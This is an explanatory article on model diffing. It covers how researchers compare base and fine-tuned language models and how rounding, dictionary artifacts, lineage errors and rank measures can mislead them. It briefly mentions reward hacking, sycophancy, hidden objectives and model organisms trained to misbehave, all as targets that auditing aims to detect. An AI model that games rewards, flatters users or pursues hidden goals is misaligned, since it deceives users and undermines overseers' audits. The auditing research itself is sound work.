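# Telling real fine-tuning changes from method artifacts when comparing base and tuned models

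## What is compared, and what can go wrong?

Model diffing is the study of how two neural networks differ. Usually the two are a base language model and a tuned model, which is the base model after further training. Researchers compare the networks' weights, internal activity or outputs to try to work out what the training changed.

A language model starts as a network with random weights. In pretraining, its developers have it predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and adjust the weights to make the real next token more probable. The resulting model continues documents fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues this kind of training on requests paired with good answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and makes the better one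 more probable relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often chain these stages. OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. A tuned model meant for dialogue is called a chat model.

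Safety researchers compare base and tuned models because much worrying behaviour enters during tuning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally, cite reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting the scoring procedure) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A list of what tuning changed might expose such behaviour before release. It may also be easier to produce than a full account of the model. Fine-tuning uses far less computation than pretraining, so Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect its effects to be limited in scope. *Diff Mining* (2026) adds that a hidden objective may be invisible in a model's answers but still shift the probabilities behind them, and auditors can detect that shift only by comparing the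 model with a second one.

### Weights, activations and their differences

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They sit in matrices and stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular text, so they change with every token. For any one matrix, the weight update is

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base

Most work on activations looks at the residual stream, a running vector that the network keeps for each token. Every layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both read from the stream and add their output back to it:

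h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The vector at layer ℓ is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. To get the activation difference, researchers run both models on the same text and subtract at the same layer and token:

δ = h_tuned − h_base

ΔW and δ are connected, though not simply. Suppose a matrix receives the input x in the base model and x′ in the tuned model. Its outputs then differ by

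W_tuned x′ − W_base x = ΔW x′ + W_base (x′ − x)

ΔW x′ comes from the change in this matrix, while W_base (x′ − x) passes along changes from earlier layers, so a large δ at layer 13 does not mean that training altered layer 13.

Subtracting one network's activations from another's may not yield anything meaningful, because no axis of the residual stream has a fixed role. Barez and colleagues explain that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the computation. Two models that start from different random weights generally end up with unrelated coordinates, so the difference between their activations is close to meaningless.

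A tuned model avoids this problem because its training starts from a copy of the base weights and usually does not move them far. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) measured seven released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found updates of 1–13% of the size of the weights. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) compared patterns of neuron activity before and after tuning in the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 families and found only small differences at each layer. Subtraction is therefore a reasonable approximation, but tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and an old concept in a new position is easy to mistake for a new concept.

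### One vector, several decompositions

A residual-stream vector may have thousands of coordinates, and a single coordinate often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore try to break the vector into more meaningful parts. A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions, usually many more than the vector has coordinates, that approximates each vector as a weighted sum of just a few of them. Each entry in the dictionary, called a latent, has a fixed direction and an activation strength that varies from token to token.

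Training aims to keep both the reconstruction error and the number of active latents small. The number of active latents provides no useful gradient, so a common version penalises the sum of their strengths instead (an L1 penalty). Researchers hope that each latent will match a concept, such as "the user has said something false".

That hope can fail even when the reconstruction is perfect. Take the activation (5, 0) and two small dictionaries, A and B, whose directions all have length one. Dictionary A holds (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6):

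3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 4 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1.8 + 3.2, 2.4 − 2.4) = (5, 0)

Dictionary B holds (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6):

3 × (0.6, −0.8) + 4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.8 + 3.2, −2.4 + 2.4) = (5, 0)

Both reconstructions are exact and use two latents whose strengths sum to 7. A and B are equally good on this vector by every measure that training uses, but they have no direction in common. A researcher using A might find that (0.6, 0.8) tends to be active when the model declines a request, and label it "refusal". A colleague studying the same activation with B would find no such latent.

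Sparsity rules out some decompositions. A dictionary that contained (1, 0) would need only one latent, at strength 5, to represent (5, 0), and training would favour it if many activations lay along that line. Real dictionaries also have to fit many activations at once, which narrows the choice further. Classical theory gives conditions under which training recovers the true directions, up to their order and scale. Roughly, the directions must be close enough to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues doubt that language models meet these conditions, because the models' internal features are so heavily correlated. They also leave open whether a single true set of features exists.

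### Testing whether a difference matters

A direction can differ between two models without affecting what either one writes, so researchers test for an effect by changing the activations. Steering adds the direction, scaled by a chosen amount, to a model's activations while it runs. If the output changes in the expected way, the direction has some causal influence, although the experiment does not reveal the mechanism. Patching copies activations from one run into another, for instance from the base model into the tuned model at a single layer, and the remaining layers then run as usual.

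KL divergence measures how much two models' next-token probabilities differ, and is zero when they are the same. Minder and colleagues combine patching with KL divergence on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They feed the base model's middle-layer activations into the chat model, add back the contribution of selected latents, and measure how close the output is to the unmodified chat model's.

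### Four sources of misleading results

The simplest failures are file and rounding errors, which make the numbers wrong before they are subtracted. Developers usually release models in bf16, a number format that keeps 8 significant bits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bf16 values are 1/128 apart, so if training adds 0.003 to a weight of exactly 1, the result rounds back to 1. In initial experiments, Altaf stored the weights in bf16 during training. Between 77% and 98% of them never changed, and rounding produced the "update" that remained.

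A decomposition artifact is an apparent difference that comes from how the dictionary splits activations. The risk is especially plain in a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on two models together, in which each latent has one shared strength and a separate direction for each model. Suppose that the base model and the chat model both represent some concept by the direction (0.6, 0.8), at strength 3. One latent can serve both models. Two latents can do the same job, one with its base direction set to zero and the other with its chat direction set to zero. The reconstructions are identical. Minder and colleagues show that the L1 penalty is identical too, since it multiplies a latent's strength by the summed lengths of its two directions:

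- One shared latent: 3 × (1 + 1) = 6
- Two separate latents: 3 × (0 + 1) + 3 × (1 + 0) = 6

The two-latent solution contains a latent that seems to exist only in the chat model. Tuning did nothing to this concept at all.

Generic training effects are harder to spot because the measurement is correct. Altaf tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on instruction data and measured how concentrated the weight updates were. On average, the strongest direction in a matrix's update held 4.2% of the update's energy (the sum of its squared entries), against 0.6% for random matrices of the same shape. Altaf also trained the same base model on Wikipedia articles and on Python code, where the figures were 4.0% and 3.8%. The concentration is real, but it isn't specific to instruction data.

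Finally, test models that are too easy mislead researchers about how well their methods work. Checking a method requires a case where the answer is known, so researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have some unusual behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 of these. One had learned false facts about baking cakes. The researchers averaged δ over the opening tokens of unrelated web text and steered that model with the result. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began to write about cake baking.

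The method's success depends on the training data. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, automated investigators with access to the differences between the base and tuned models no longer averaged above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 meant naming the broad topic. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no readable trace. A high score on the original test models is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on a real chat model.

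The strength of a planted behaviour does not fully explain how easily interpretability methods can read it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 test models and ensured that variants with the same planted behaviour displayed it about equally often. How easily the methods could read the behaviour still depended heavily on how the model had learned it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that proxies for a test model's realism correlate with how auditable it is, though this does not show that one causes the other.

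### Why artifacts and generic effects need different controls

Decomposition artifacts and generic training effects can both lead a researcher to credit the tuning with something it did not do, or that any tuning would have done, but they require quite different checks.

When the problem is a decomposition artifact, the reported difference comes from the dictionary, not the models. Researchers can check for this with the same two models and no further training, by testing whether the base model's activations contain the direction that the dictionary left out.

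A generic training effect will correctly pass that test, because the tuned model did change. The error is attributing the change to the wrong cause, and comparing the two models alone cannot correct it. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) notes that comparing public pairs of base and instruction-tuned models cannot identify which component of the training recipe produced a given change. Identifying the cause requires a matched control, which is a second fine-tune of the same base model that leaves out the content under study.

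*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on data that induces misconduct with controls trained on the same prompts in the same format but with different completions. The average score for dangerous content rose by 0.175 with the misconduct data and fell by 0.016 in the controls. This is good evidence that the completions caused the rise, rather than the format or subject area. However, one control, Ministral-3-14B tuned on secure code, shifted by 0.275 averaged across behaviours, while no other control exceeded 0.090. For that model, comparing only the base and misconduct-tuned versions would have attributed to the content of the misconduct data a shift that fine-tuning itself could have caused.

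However, a matched control does not protect against a bad decomposition. A crosscoder trained on the base model and the control may split different concepts than one trained on the base model and the tuned model. Their lists of new latents would then differ, and the difference would look like an effect of the training content even if both lists were artifacts.

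## When is the difference between two weight files a real update?

The difference between two weight files may not reflect what training changed. The files may store weights with too little precision to record small changes. The second model may not have been fine-tuned from the first, or the same position in the two files may hold different parts of the network.

### How bfloat16 loses small updates

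Each bf16 number has an exponent, which places it between two neighbouring powers of two, and its 8 significant bits divide that interval into 128 equal steps. For a weight w with 2^e ≤ |w| < 2^(e+1),

step = 2^(e−7)

The step between adjacent representable values grows with the weight and is always roughly 0.4–0.8% of it. Between 8 and 16, for instance, the step is 1/16, eight times as large as between 1 and 2.

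In bf16, an update of 0.000003, a typical size in reinforcement learning (RL), leaves a weight of about 0.01 unchanged. The weight lies between 2^−7 and 2^−6, where bf16 values are 2^−14, or about 0.000061, apart. The value nearest to 0.01 is 0.0100098, and the next one up is 0.0100708. Adding the update gives 0.0100128, which is well below the midpoint of 0.0100403, so the result rounds back to 0.0100098. The same update would change a weight of about 0.0001, because the steps there are so small that the weight would move by about six of them.

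Most training software guards against this loss by keeping a master copy of the weights in fp32, a format with 24 significant bits, and rounding only the copy it computes with. Eleven updates of 0.000003 in the same direction would then move the master copy past the midpoint between two adjacent bf16 values, and the bf16 weight would change. Without a master copy, rounding erases each update before the next one is added, so the weight stays the same.

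Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, audited 12 open codebases for training robot-control models. Nine had a default or documented recipe with bf16 weights and no fp32 master copy, and four of those applied it to full weight matrices. At a tenth of the default learning rate (the setting that scales each update), adding the master copy raised one model's success rate on a set of tasks from 5.1% to 80.9%. Training loss fell with or without the copy, so the problem was not visible in the loss curve.

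A weight that is identical in two bf16 files is the same in both released models, whether or not training used a master copy. This doesn't show that training never computed a nonzero update for it.

### Does reinforcement learning change only a small part of the network?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after RL, counting preference-tuning methods such as DPO as RL. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed, compared with only 6–15% after SFT. The changes were spread about evenly over the layers, and the researchers concluded that RL updates a small subnetwork and leaves the rest effectively unchanged. From the saved checkpoints of one run, they estimated that about 70% of the weights were untouched throughout training. But in a saved bf16 checkpoint, a weight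 that received no update looks the same as one that received only updates too small to store.

A second problem was that Mukherjee and colleagues' test counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For weights below about 0.002, a full bf16 step is smaller than that, so the test counted some weights as unchanged even though their stored values had changed. Their appendix gives results for stricter tolerances. With a tolerance of 0.00000001, the unchanged share fell from 96.0% to 71.8% for one model and from 80.8% to 52.5% for another, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% for DeepSeek-Math.

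Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one. They count a weight as unchanged if it differs by at most 0.1% of its size. Two different bf16 numbers always differ by more than that, so the test amounts to asking whether the stored bits are identical. These are some of their results:

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
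| Qwen 1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL, mixed tasks | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT, maths and code | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | RL, maths | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT, maths | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | RL, maths | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RL, maths | 91.7% |

The lowest RL figure they found, 36.3%, comes from a model with an unusually long RL run. Most of these models were not in the earlier study, so the lower figures do not measure the effect of the better test alone. The gap between SFT and RL is still large.

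The two groups disagree about what the gap means. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL so that more updates would exceed a rounding step, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. A higher learning rate would not have changed weights that were receiving no gradient (the signal that determines which way training moves each weight).

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next. They explain this partly by how Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into updates, scales each update. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. The result usually has a magnitude of about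 1 or less, so an update is seldom much larger than the learning rate, however large the gradient.

At a learning rate of 0.000003, an update of that size is usually lost to bf16 rounding if the weight is larger than about 0.0008. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, 95–98% of weights were larger than that. Fewer updates would be lost at a higher learning rate, but in their experiments RL became unstable above about 0.000005. RL therefore tends to run at learning rates where most of the updates in a step don't change the bf16 weights.

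*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence by comparing the same RL updates in several number formats. In a 30-billion-parameter model, 99.5% of the fp32 master weights changed at a typical step. After conversion to fp16, which has 11 significant bits, only 2.4% had changed, compared with 0.6% in the coarser bf16 and 0.07% in the still coarser fp8. The training is the same in each case, so the sparsity comes from converting the weights.

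These figures are for single steps, so they aren't comparable to the 36–92% that Zhu and colleagues measured over whole runs. Small updates add up in the master copy and eventually cross a rounding boundary. In a run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, the share of unchanged weights fell gradually towards about 80%. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds a decline as RL proceeds, though it still uses the fixed tolerance of 0.00001.

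### What remains true of RL

RL as developers currently practise it moves most weights very little. If training kept an fp32 master copy, a weight that is unchanged at the end has moved by a net amount of less than half a bf16 step, or at most about 0.4% of its size. In a 14-billion-parameter model, RL left 68% of the weights unchanged, while SFT on the same base left only 19% unchanged. That is a substantial difference between the two kinds of training, but it isn't evidence that RL updates only a few weights.

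Whether RL itself is responsible is less clear. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own answers, filtered for quality, left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while DPO on data unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged. They conclude that the main factor is how close the training text is to what the model would already have written. That seems plausible, but some of their comparisons use public checkpoints whose training differed in other ways, possibly including the learning rate.

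They also retrained two models while freezing every weight outside the subnetwork. The restricted versions scored slightly higher than the originals, averaging 41.9 against 40.3 on one set of tests and 72.2 against 69.8 on the other. Training a subset of the weights was therefore enough in these two cases. This result holds whether or not the frozen weights had zero gradients in the original run.

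The changes also occur in fairly consistent places. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that began from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. They measured the overlap between the sets of changed positions, from 0 (no shared positions) to 1 (identical sets). In one attention matrix in the middle of the network, the overlap averaged 0.58, compared with 0.43 for randomly placed changes.

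Zhu and colleagues attribute this consistency to the structure of the pretrained weights, which they argue steers RL towards certain regions. But rounding must account for some of it. Small weights cross a rounding boundary more easily than large ones, and all five runs started with the same small weights in the same places. Zhu and colleagues also find that the visible changes fall on small weights more often than chance would predict. So the overlap would exceed the random baseline even if training made equally large updates to all weights, and their figures do not show how much of the overlap remains after controlling for weight size.

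### How much of a small update is rounding?

Rounding can also add differences that training did not make. When two files are rounded separately, each weight has a small rounding error in each file, and the difference between those errors remains in ΔW. It is negligible compared with a large update but can be larger than a small one.

Altaf repeated the runs that bf16 storage had spoiled, this time with fp32 weights, and at most about one weight in 100,000 was unchanged after training. Altaf recommends that anyone who measures updates count the identical weights, which takes very little work.

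Researchers who study released models cannot rerun the training, so Altaf estimated a rounding floor for each pair of models. Any matrix can be split into directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Altaf simulated a random error of up to half a bf16 step in every weight of both files and used the largest singular value of the resulting error matrix as the floor. Rounding errors alone cannot produce a stronger direction, so any direction above the floor must include a real change.

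For most of the released pairs, 91–100% of the directions in the update were above the floor. For OLMo 2 1B, only 13% were above it in the DPO stage, and only 3% in the RL stage that followed. Both of these updates were less than 0.5% of the size of the weights, which is about the size of a single bf16 step. The DPO stage left 39% of the weights unchanged, and the RL stage left 52% unchanged.

Some of the other 87% and 97% of directions are probably real, because the floor is too high for very small updates. The simulation draws the errors in the two files independently, but when a weight barely moves, both files round it to the same value and the errors cancel. Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from these two stages, which seems right. Studying them would require fp32 checkpoints.

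### Does the tuned model descend from this base?

Even precise files can't show what fine-tuning changed if the base is the wrong one. Altaf therefore checked each pair's lineage by computing the cosine between the two sets of weights, treated as long vectors. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and unrelated models should score about 0. All seven ordinary pairs of base and instruction-tuned models scored at least 0.99.

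The released OLMo 2 1B SFT model had a cosine of 0.00 with the main revision of its supposed base model across all 112 matrices that Altaf compared. Altaf concluded that the two did not share their initial random weights. The developers had also published checkpoints from the middle of the base model's training. Altaf used the last checkpoint of one of those runs as the base instead, because it had a cosine of 0.995 with the SFT model. The model's documentation does not explain the mismatch, and Altaf had not confirmed its cause with the developers.

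The difference between the unrelated models was meaningless, but it was almost indistinguishable from a real update on a measure of how many directions share an update's strength. It scored 0.077, while the real SFT update scored 0.080 and random matrices scored 0.336.

The measure ignores the overall size of the difference, which would have been a strong clue to whether the update was real. The real SFT update was 9.8% of the size of the weights, while the difference between two unrelated vectors of equal length is about 141% of the length of either one.

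A model can have a low cosine even against the correct base. Altaf's three specialist models for maths and code scored only 0.20–0.60 against their bases, because they had been trained on far more data than the ordinary instruction-tuned models. A score in that range is a reason to check the model's documented history. Recording the exact revision of both files also helps, since the OLMo problem could not have been caught from a model's name alone.

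### Why position matters

Two weight files can differ greatly and still define exactly the same function. The simplest case is an MLP, whose hidden units each read the input, apply a fixed nonlinear function f and write to the output. Suppose there is one input x and two hidden units. The first has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 3, and the second has 2 and 5. The output is

3 f(x) + 5 f(2x)

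Now swap the units, moving each one's input and output weights together. The output becomes

5 f(2x) + 3 f(x)

This is the same sum in a different order, so the network has not changed. But the list of input weights has gone from (1, 2) to (2, 1). Subtracting the files gives an "update" of (1, −1) for the input weights and (2, −2) for the output weights, with every entry non-zero.

The same holds for any number of units. Let P be a matrix that reorders them. Because f acts on each unit separately, reordering before or after f makes no difference, and

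W_out Pᵀ f(P W_in x) = W_out Pᵀ P f(W_in x) = W_out f(W_in x)

A layer with n hidden units has n! such orderings. MLPs in current language models often compute each hidden unit from two input matrices, and the argument still holds if both are reordered the same way.

Attention weights can also change without affecting what the model computes. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and one can reorder the heads or rotate the space inside each one, provided that the matrices on both sides change to match. Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base this way and then trained the model with RL. In those layers, the positions that training changed overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than chance would predict. In the other layers, the overlap stayed high.

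They take this as causal evidence that the pretrained structure steers the updates. The experiment shows that the pattern depends on how the weights are arranged. But reordering and rotating the weights also moves the small ones, so the experiment can't distinguish their explanation from the simpler one about rounding.

Ordinary fine-tuning rarely reorders hidden units, because it starts from a copy of the base weights and each unit normally keeps its position. The units may not line up if the models were trained separately or a conversion tool has rearranged one of the files. A reordered copy can have a cosine near zero with the original in the affected matrices, just as an unrelated model would. Running both models on the same text distinguishes the two cases, because a reordered copy gives the same outputs up to tiny arithmetic errors. A researcher would then have to match up the units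 before subtracting the weights.

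## What does the rank of a weight update show?

The update to a single weight matrix can contain millions of numbers, so researchers often summarise it by its rank, roughly the number of independent directions it uses. The lower the rank, the more it suggests a small, targeted change rather than a diffuse one. But rank has several definitions, which can give very different values for the same matrix, and any of these values means little unless compared with the value for a random matrix.

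### Singular values and five ways to count directions

Splitting a matrix into directions means writing it as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each direction responds to one input pattern v and writes one output pattern u, with the singular value σ as its strength. The input patterns are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output patterns. The number of directions, r, is the smaller of the matrix's height and width, and σ₁ is the largest singular value. The squared singular values add up to the energy of the matrix, so direction i holds the share

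pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

Strictly, the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Real updates nearly always have full rank, because training changes the weights at least slightly in every direction. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4, even though the first value contributes 100 of the matrix's total energy (the sum of the squared singular values) of 100 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 103. Researchers therefore use less strict measures, and Altaf compared five of them.

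- **Threshold count:** the number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest. The cutoff here is 0.1, so the count is 4.
- **90% energy rank:** the smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the energy. The top direction alone holds 100/103, or 97%, so the answer is 1.
- **Entropy effective rank (eRank):** exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of the singular values. The shares are 10/13, 1/13, 1/13 and 1/13, their entropy is 0.79, and exp(0.79) is about 2.2.
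- **Participation ratio:** 1 / Σ pᵢ². This gives 103² / (100² + 1 + 1 + 1), or about 1.06.
- **Stable rank:** the energy divided by σ₁², which equals 1/p₁. This gives 103/100 = 1.03.

The matrix has four directions, and nearly all of its energy is in one of them. The threshold count reflects only the number of directions, while stable rank mostly reflects how concentrated the energy is.

### What would a random matrix score?

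Altaf divides each measure by r, so that matrices of different shapes can be averaged. A stable rank of 0.25 on this scale sounds low, but a square matrix of pure noise has about that value. If a large m × n matrix contains independent random numbers with variance 1, its energy is about mn and its largest singular value is about √m + √n. Its stable rank is therefore close to

mn / (√m + √n)²

For a square matrix this is n/4, a quarter of the maximum. For a 4864 × 896 matrix, the shape of some MLP matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B, it is 0.49 of the maximum. Altaf checked the formula on the difference between two random initialisations of that model and found it accurate to within 0.01 for every matrix shape.

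These are the averages for Qwen2.5-0.5B after SFT on instruction data:

| Measure, as a share of the maximum | SFT update | Random matrices | Gap | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% | 0.976 |
| eRank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% | 0.846 |
| 90% energy rank | 0.541 | 0.716 | 24% | 0.590 |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 | 49% | 0.537 |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% | 0.178 |

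Counting the singular values above a cutoff puts the update at 97% of full rank, close to the rank of noise. Its stable rank, however, is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both measures are accurate, because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones that still holds most of the energy. The count also depends on the cutoff, which is arbitrary. When Altaf raised it from 1% to 10% of the largest singular value, the gap between the update and noise grew from 2% to 18%.

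A high rank is easy to misread. Mukherjee and colleagues reported that RL and preference-tuning updates had 99.2–99.8% of the maximum rank, and inferred that although RL changes few weights, its updates span almost the whole available space. They didn't report the rank of random noise for comparison. A large matrix with random numbers in a randomly chosen fifth of its entries would almost certainly have full rank, so we can learn little about RL from their figure. Rounding can also raise the rank of updates this small by adding weak directions.

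*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) tested whether full fine-tuning produces updates of as low a rank as LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains an added low-rank matrix. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama-2-7B on code. After only 0.25 billion tokens, capturing 90% of the update's energy took a rank 10–100 times higher than LoRA usually uses. They saw "nothing extraordinary" in the singular values of a tuned matrix, which they could imitate by adding faint random noise to a weight matrix. But they compared the full weights, where a small update barely changes the singular values. They also warn that training may find a high-rank solution when a low-rank one would have worked.

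Random matrices are a weak baseline. The pretrained weights have a stable rank of 0.178, far below that of random matrices, and the difference between two unrelated OLMo checkpoints scored almost the same as a real update. Concentrated updates also occur outside language models. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) tested models for satellite data and found an effective-rank score of 0.612 for updates to attention matrices, against 0.876 for random updates of the same size. A lower rank than random matrices shows that an update has structure, but that structure could come from any kind of training.

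### Does instruction data leave a distinctive shape?

Altaf's comparison of instructions, Wikipedia and code also covered a second small base model, SmolLM2-360M, and a further control: the same Wikipedia articles with the words of each one in random order. Within each model, every run had the same optimiser settings and nearly the same number of training tokens, except for one extra code run. These are the stable ranks of the updates:

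| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Python code, same number of steps as instructions | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Wikipedia, shuffled words | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Random matrices | 0.436 | 0.354 |

Training Qwen on instructions, Wikipedia or code gives nearly the same stable rank when the number of tokens is equal. On SmolLM2, the kind of data does matter. The three values differ by far more than those from two runs on the same kind of data, which differ by 0.0003 or less. But the value for instruction data falls between those for Wikipedia and code, so stable rank could not identify instruction data.

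Python files are long, so with equal tokens the code runs took about 700 optimiser steps, against about 1,850 for the instruction runs. An extra code run matched the steps instead, which required around 2.6 times as many code tokens and moved the code updates further from the instruction updates. One difference remained in all the comparisons, because the SFT runs computed the loss only on the answers and the controls computed it on every token.

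The shuffled text produced the most concentrated updates, although a model can learn little from it beyond how common each word is. On SmolLM2, one direction held an average of 21% of a matrix's update energy. Altaf tested whether these updates mainly push the model towards frequent tokens. The strongest directions in late layers aligned with token frequency, but so did those from the instruction and code runs, so the result remains unexplained. This result is a good reason not to treat a concentrated update as a sign of focused learning.

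Released models have had much larger and more varied training, and their weight updates don't show a distinctive shape for instruction tuning either. The update for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct has a stable rank of 0.280, compared with 0.194 for the code specialist built on the same base. At 1.5 billion parameters, the instruct model has the lower stable rank, at 0.051 compared with 0.191 for the code specialist. These models differ in both the content and the amount of their training, so only the small controlled runs can separate the effects of each.

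### Do real preferences matter to the shape?

Preference tuning allows a closer control because researchers can remove the overall preference from the data without changing the text. Altaf started from the instruction-tuned Qwen model and ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers. A control run used the same pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of them, so there was no overall preference to learn.

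On about 190 held-out pairs, the model trained on real preferences favoured the better answer 65% of the time, compared with 51% for the control, which is chance. Their updates had the same size and almost the same stable rank, 0.053 and 0.055. A second run with real preferences reached 74% accuracy and a stable rank of 0.054. So nearly all of the update's shape appeared without successful preference learning. Altaf tested only one model, and the preferences it learned were fairly weak.

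In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) split LoRA updates into the 16 strongest directions and the rest. The strong part alone produced most of the change in behaviour, while the weak part alone left the model close to its starting point. Performance fell when they matched prompts with the wrong preference pairs, and they suggested that coherent preferences help this structure to form. They did not measure the singular values of those corrupted runs. Altaf's control makes that suggestion less likely to be right, although it used full fine-tuning and a different kind of corruption.

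The strong directions can still matter a great deal to behaviour. Two updates can have equally concentrated energy and put it in different places.

### What a signed comparison can detect

Rank measures use only an update's singular values, so they ignore its direction. ΔW and −ΔW have the same singular values, although one undoes the other. This is a serious limitation for preference tuning, because swapping the two answers in a pair reverses the preference DPO learns from it.

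The cosine between two updates A and B keeps the sign:

cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here ‖A‖ is the square root of A's energy. Opposite updates have a cosine of −1. Altaf found a cosine of 0.084 between the two runs with real preferences. Their cosines with the swapped control were 0.040 for the first run and 0.001 for the second. So the signed comparison distinguished real from swapped preferences, which stable rank had not done.

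Comparing directions without their signs also failed to distinguish a real run from the swapped control. Altaf measured the overlap between the spaces spanned by the 16 strongest output directions of each update, where 1 means identical spaces. The first real run overlapped with the second by 0.28 and with the swapped control by 0.27. On Qwen, runs on instructions, Wikipedia and code overlapped by 0.20–0.22, compared with 0.04 for random spaces, but their signed cosines were at most 0.006. Fine-tuning seems to reuse some directions whatever the data, without moving the weights the same way along them.

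Some of the 0.084 cosine may come from shared training examples rather than a general preference. The second real run had 16% of the first run's pairs, and the control had all of them. If shared pairs alone made updates agree, the two real runs would still have a clearly positive cosine, while the swaps in the control would roughly cancel the effect of the pairs it shares with the second run, leaving that cosine near zero. But two Wikipedia runs with only 1% of their examples in common had a cosine of 0.080, so updates can agree without much sharing. Comparing preference runs with no pairs in common would show whether shared pairs contribute to the 0.084.

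### Does an unchanged effective rank make tuning superficial?

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timber*, measured the eRank of the full weight matrices instead of the updates. They compared base and instruct versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and found almost no change in eRank. For example, one attention matrix in Qwen3-14B had an eRank of 935 both before and after tuning. They inferred that tuning largely preserves the spaces spanned by the pretrained weights' directions. They took this as support for the view that tuning is superficial, meaning that it mostly draws on abilities the model already had.

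The measurement is correct, but the inference doesn't follow. eRank depends only on singular values, so it cannot show whether the directions stayed the same. Consider two small matrices:

A = [2 0; 0 1]  and  B = [0 1; 2 0]

The semicolon separates rows. Both matrices have singular values 2 and 1, so every measure of rank gives the same value for both. But A maps the input (1, 0) to (2, 0), while B maps it to (0, 2).

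Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, provide evidence that the changes eRank misses are the important ones. They also found that singular values barely changed across a range of training stages. For 25 stages that had raised maths-heavy benchmark scores by at least a point, they removed the part of each update that rescales the base matrix's existing directions. In 24 cases the score stayed within 4.3 points of the fully tuned model's. That margin is loose for stages with small gains, but the result suggests that most of the improvement came from changes in how the matrices connect inputs to outputs. The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which lost 20.3 points.

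### The random-update test

Altaf tested the claim about eRank more directly by adding random updates of the same size as the real ones. In all seven base and instruct pairs, both kinds of update changed the eRank of the weights by at most 0.5%. The real updates changed it 1.6–3.8 times less than the random ones, so they have some structure. But any update this small should leave the eRank nearly constant.

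For Qwen3-0.6B, Altaf also measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Model | Accuracy | Change in eRank of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | none |
| Base + random update | 4.1% | 0.50% |
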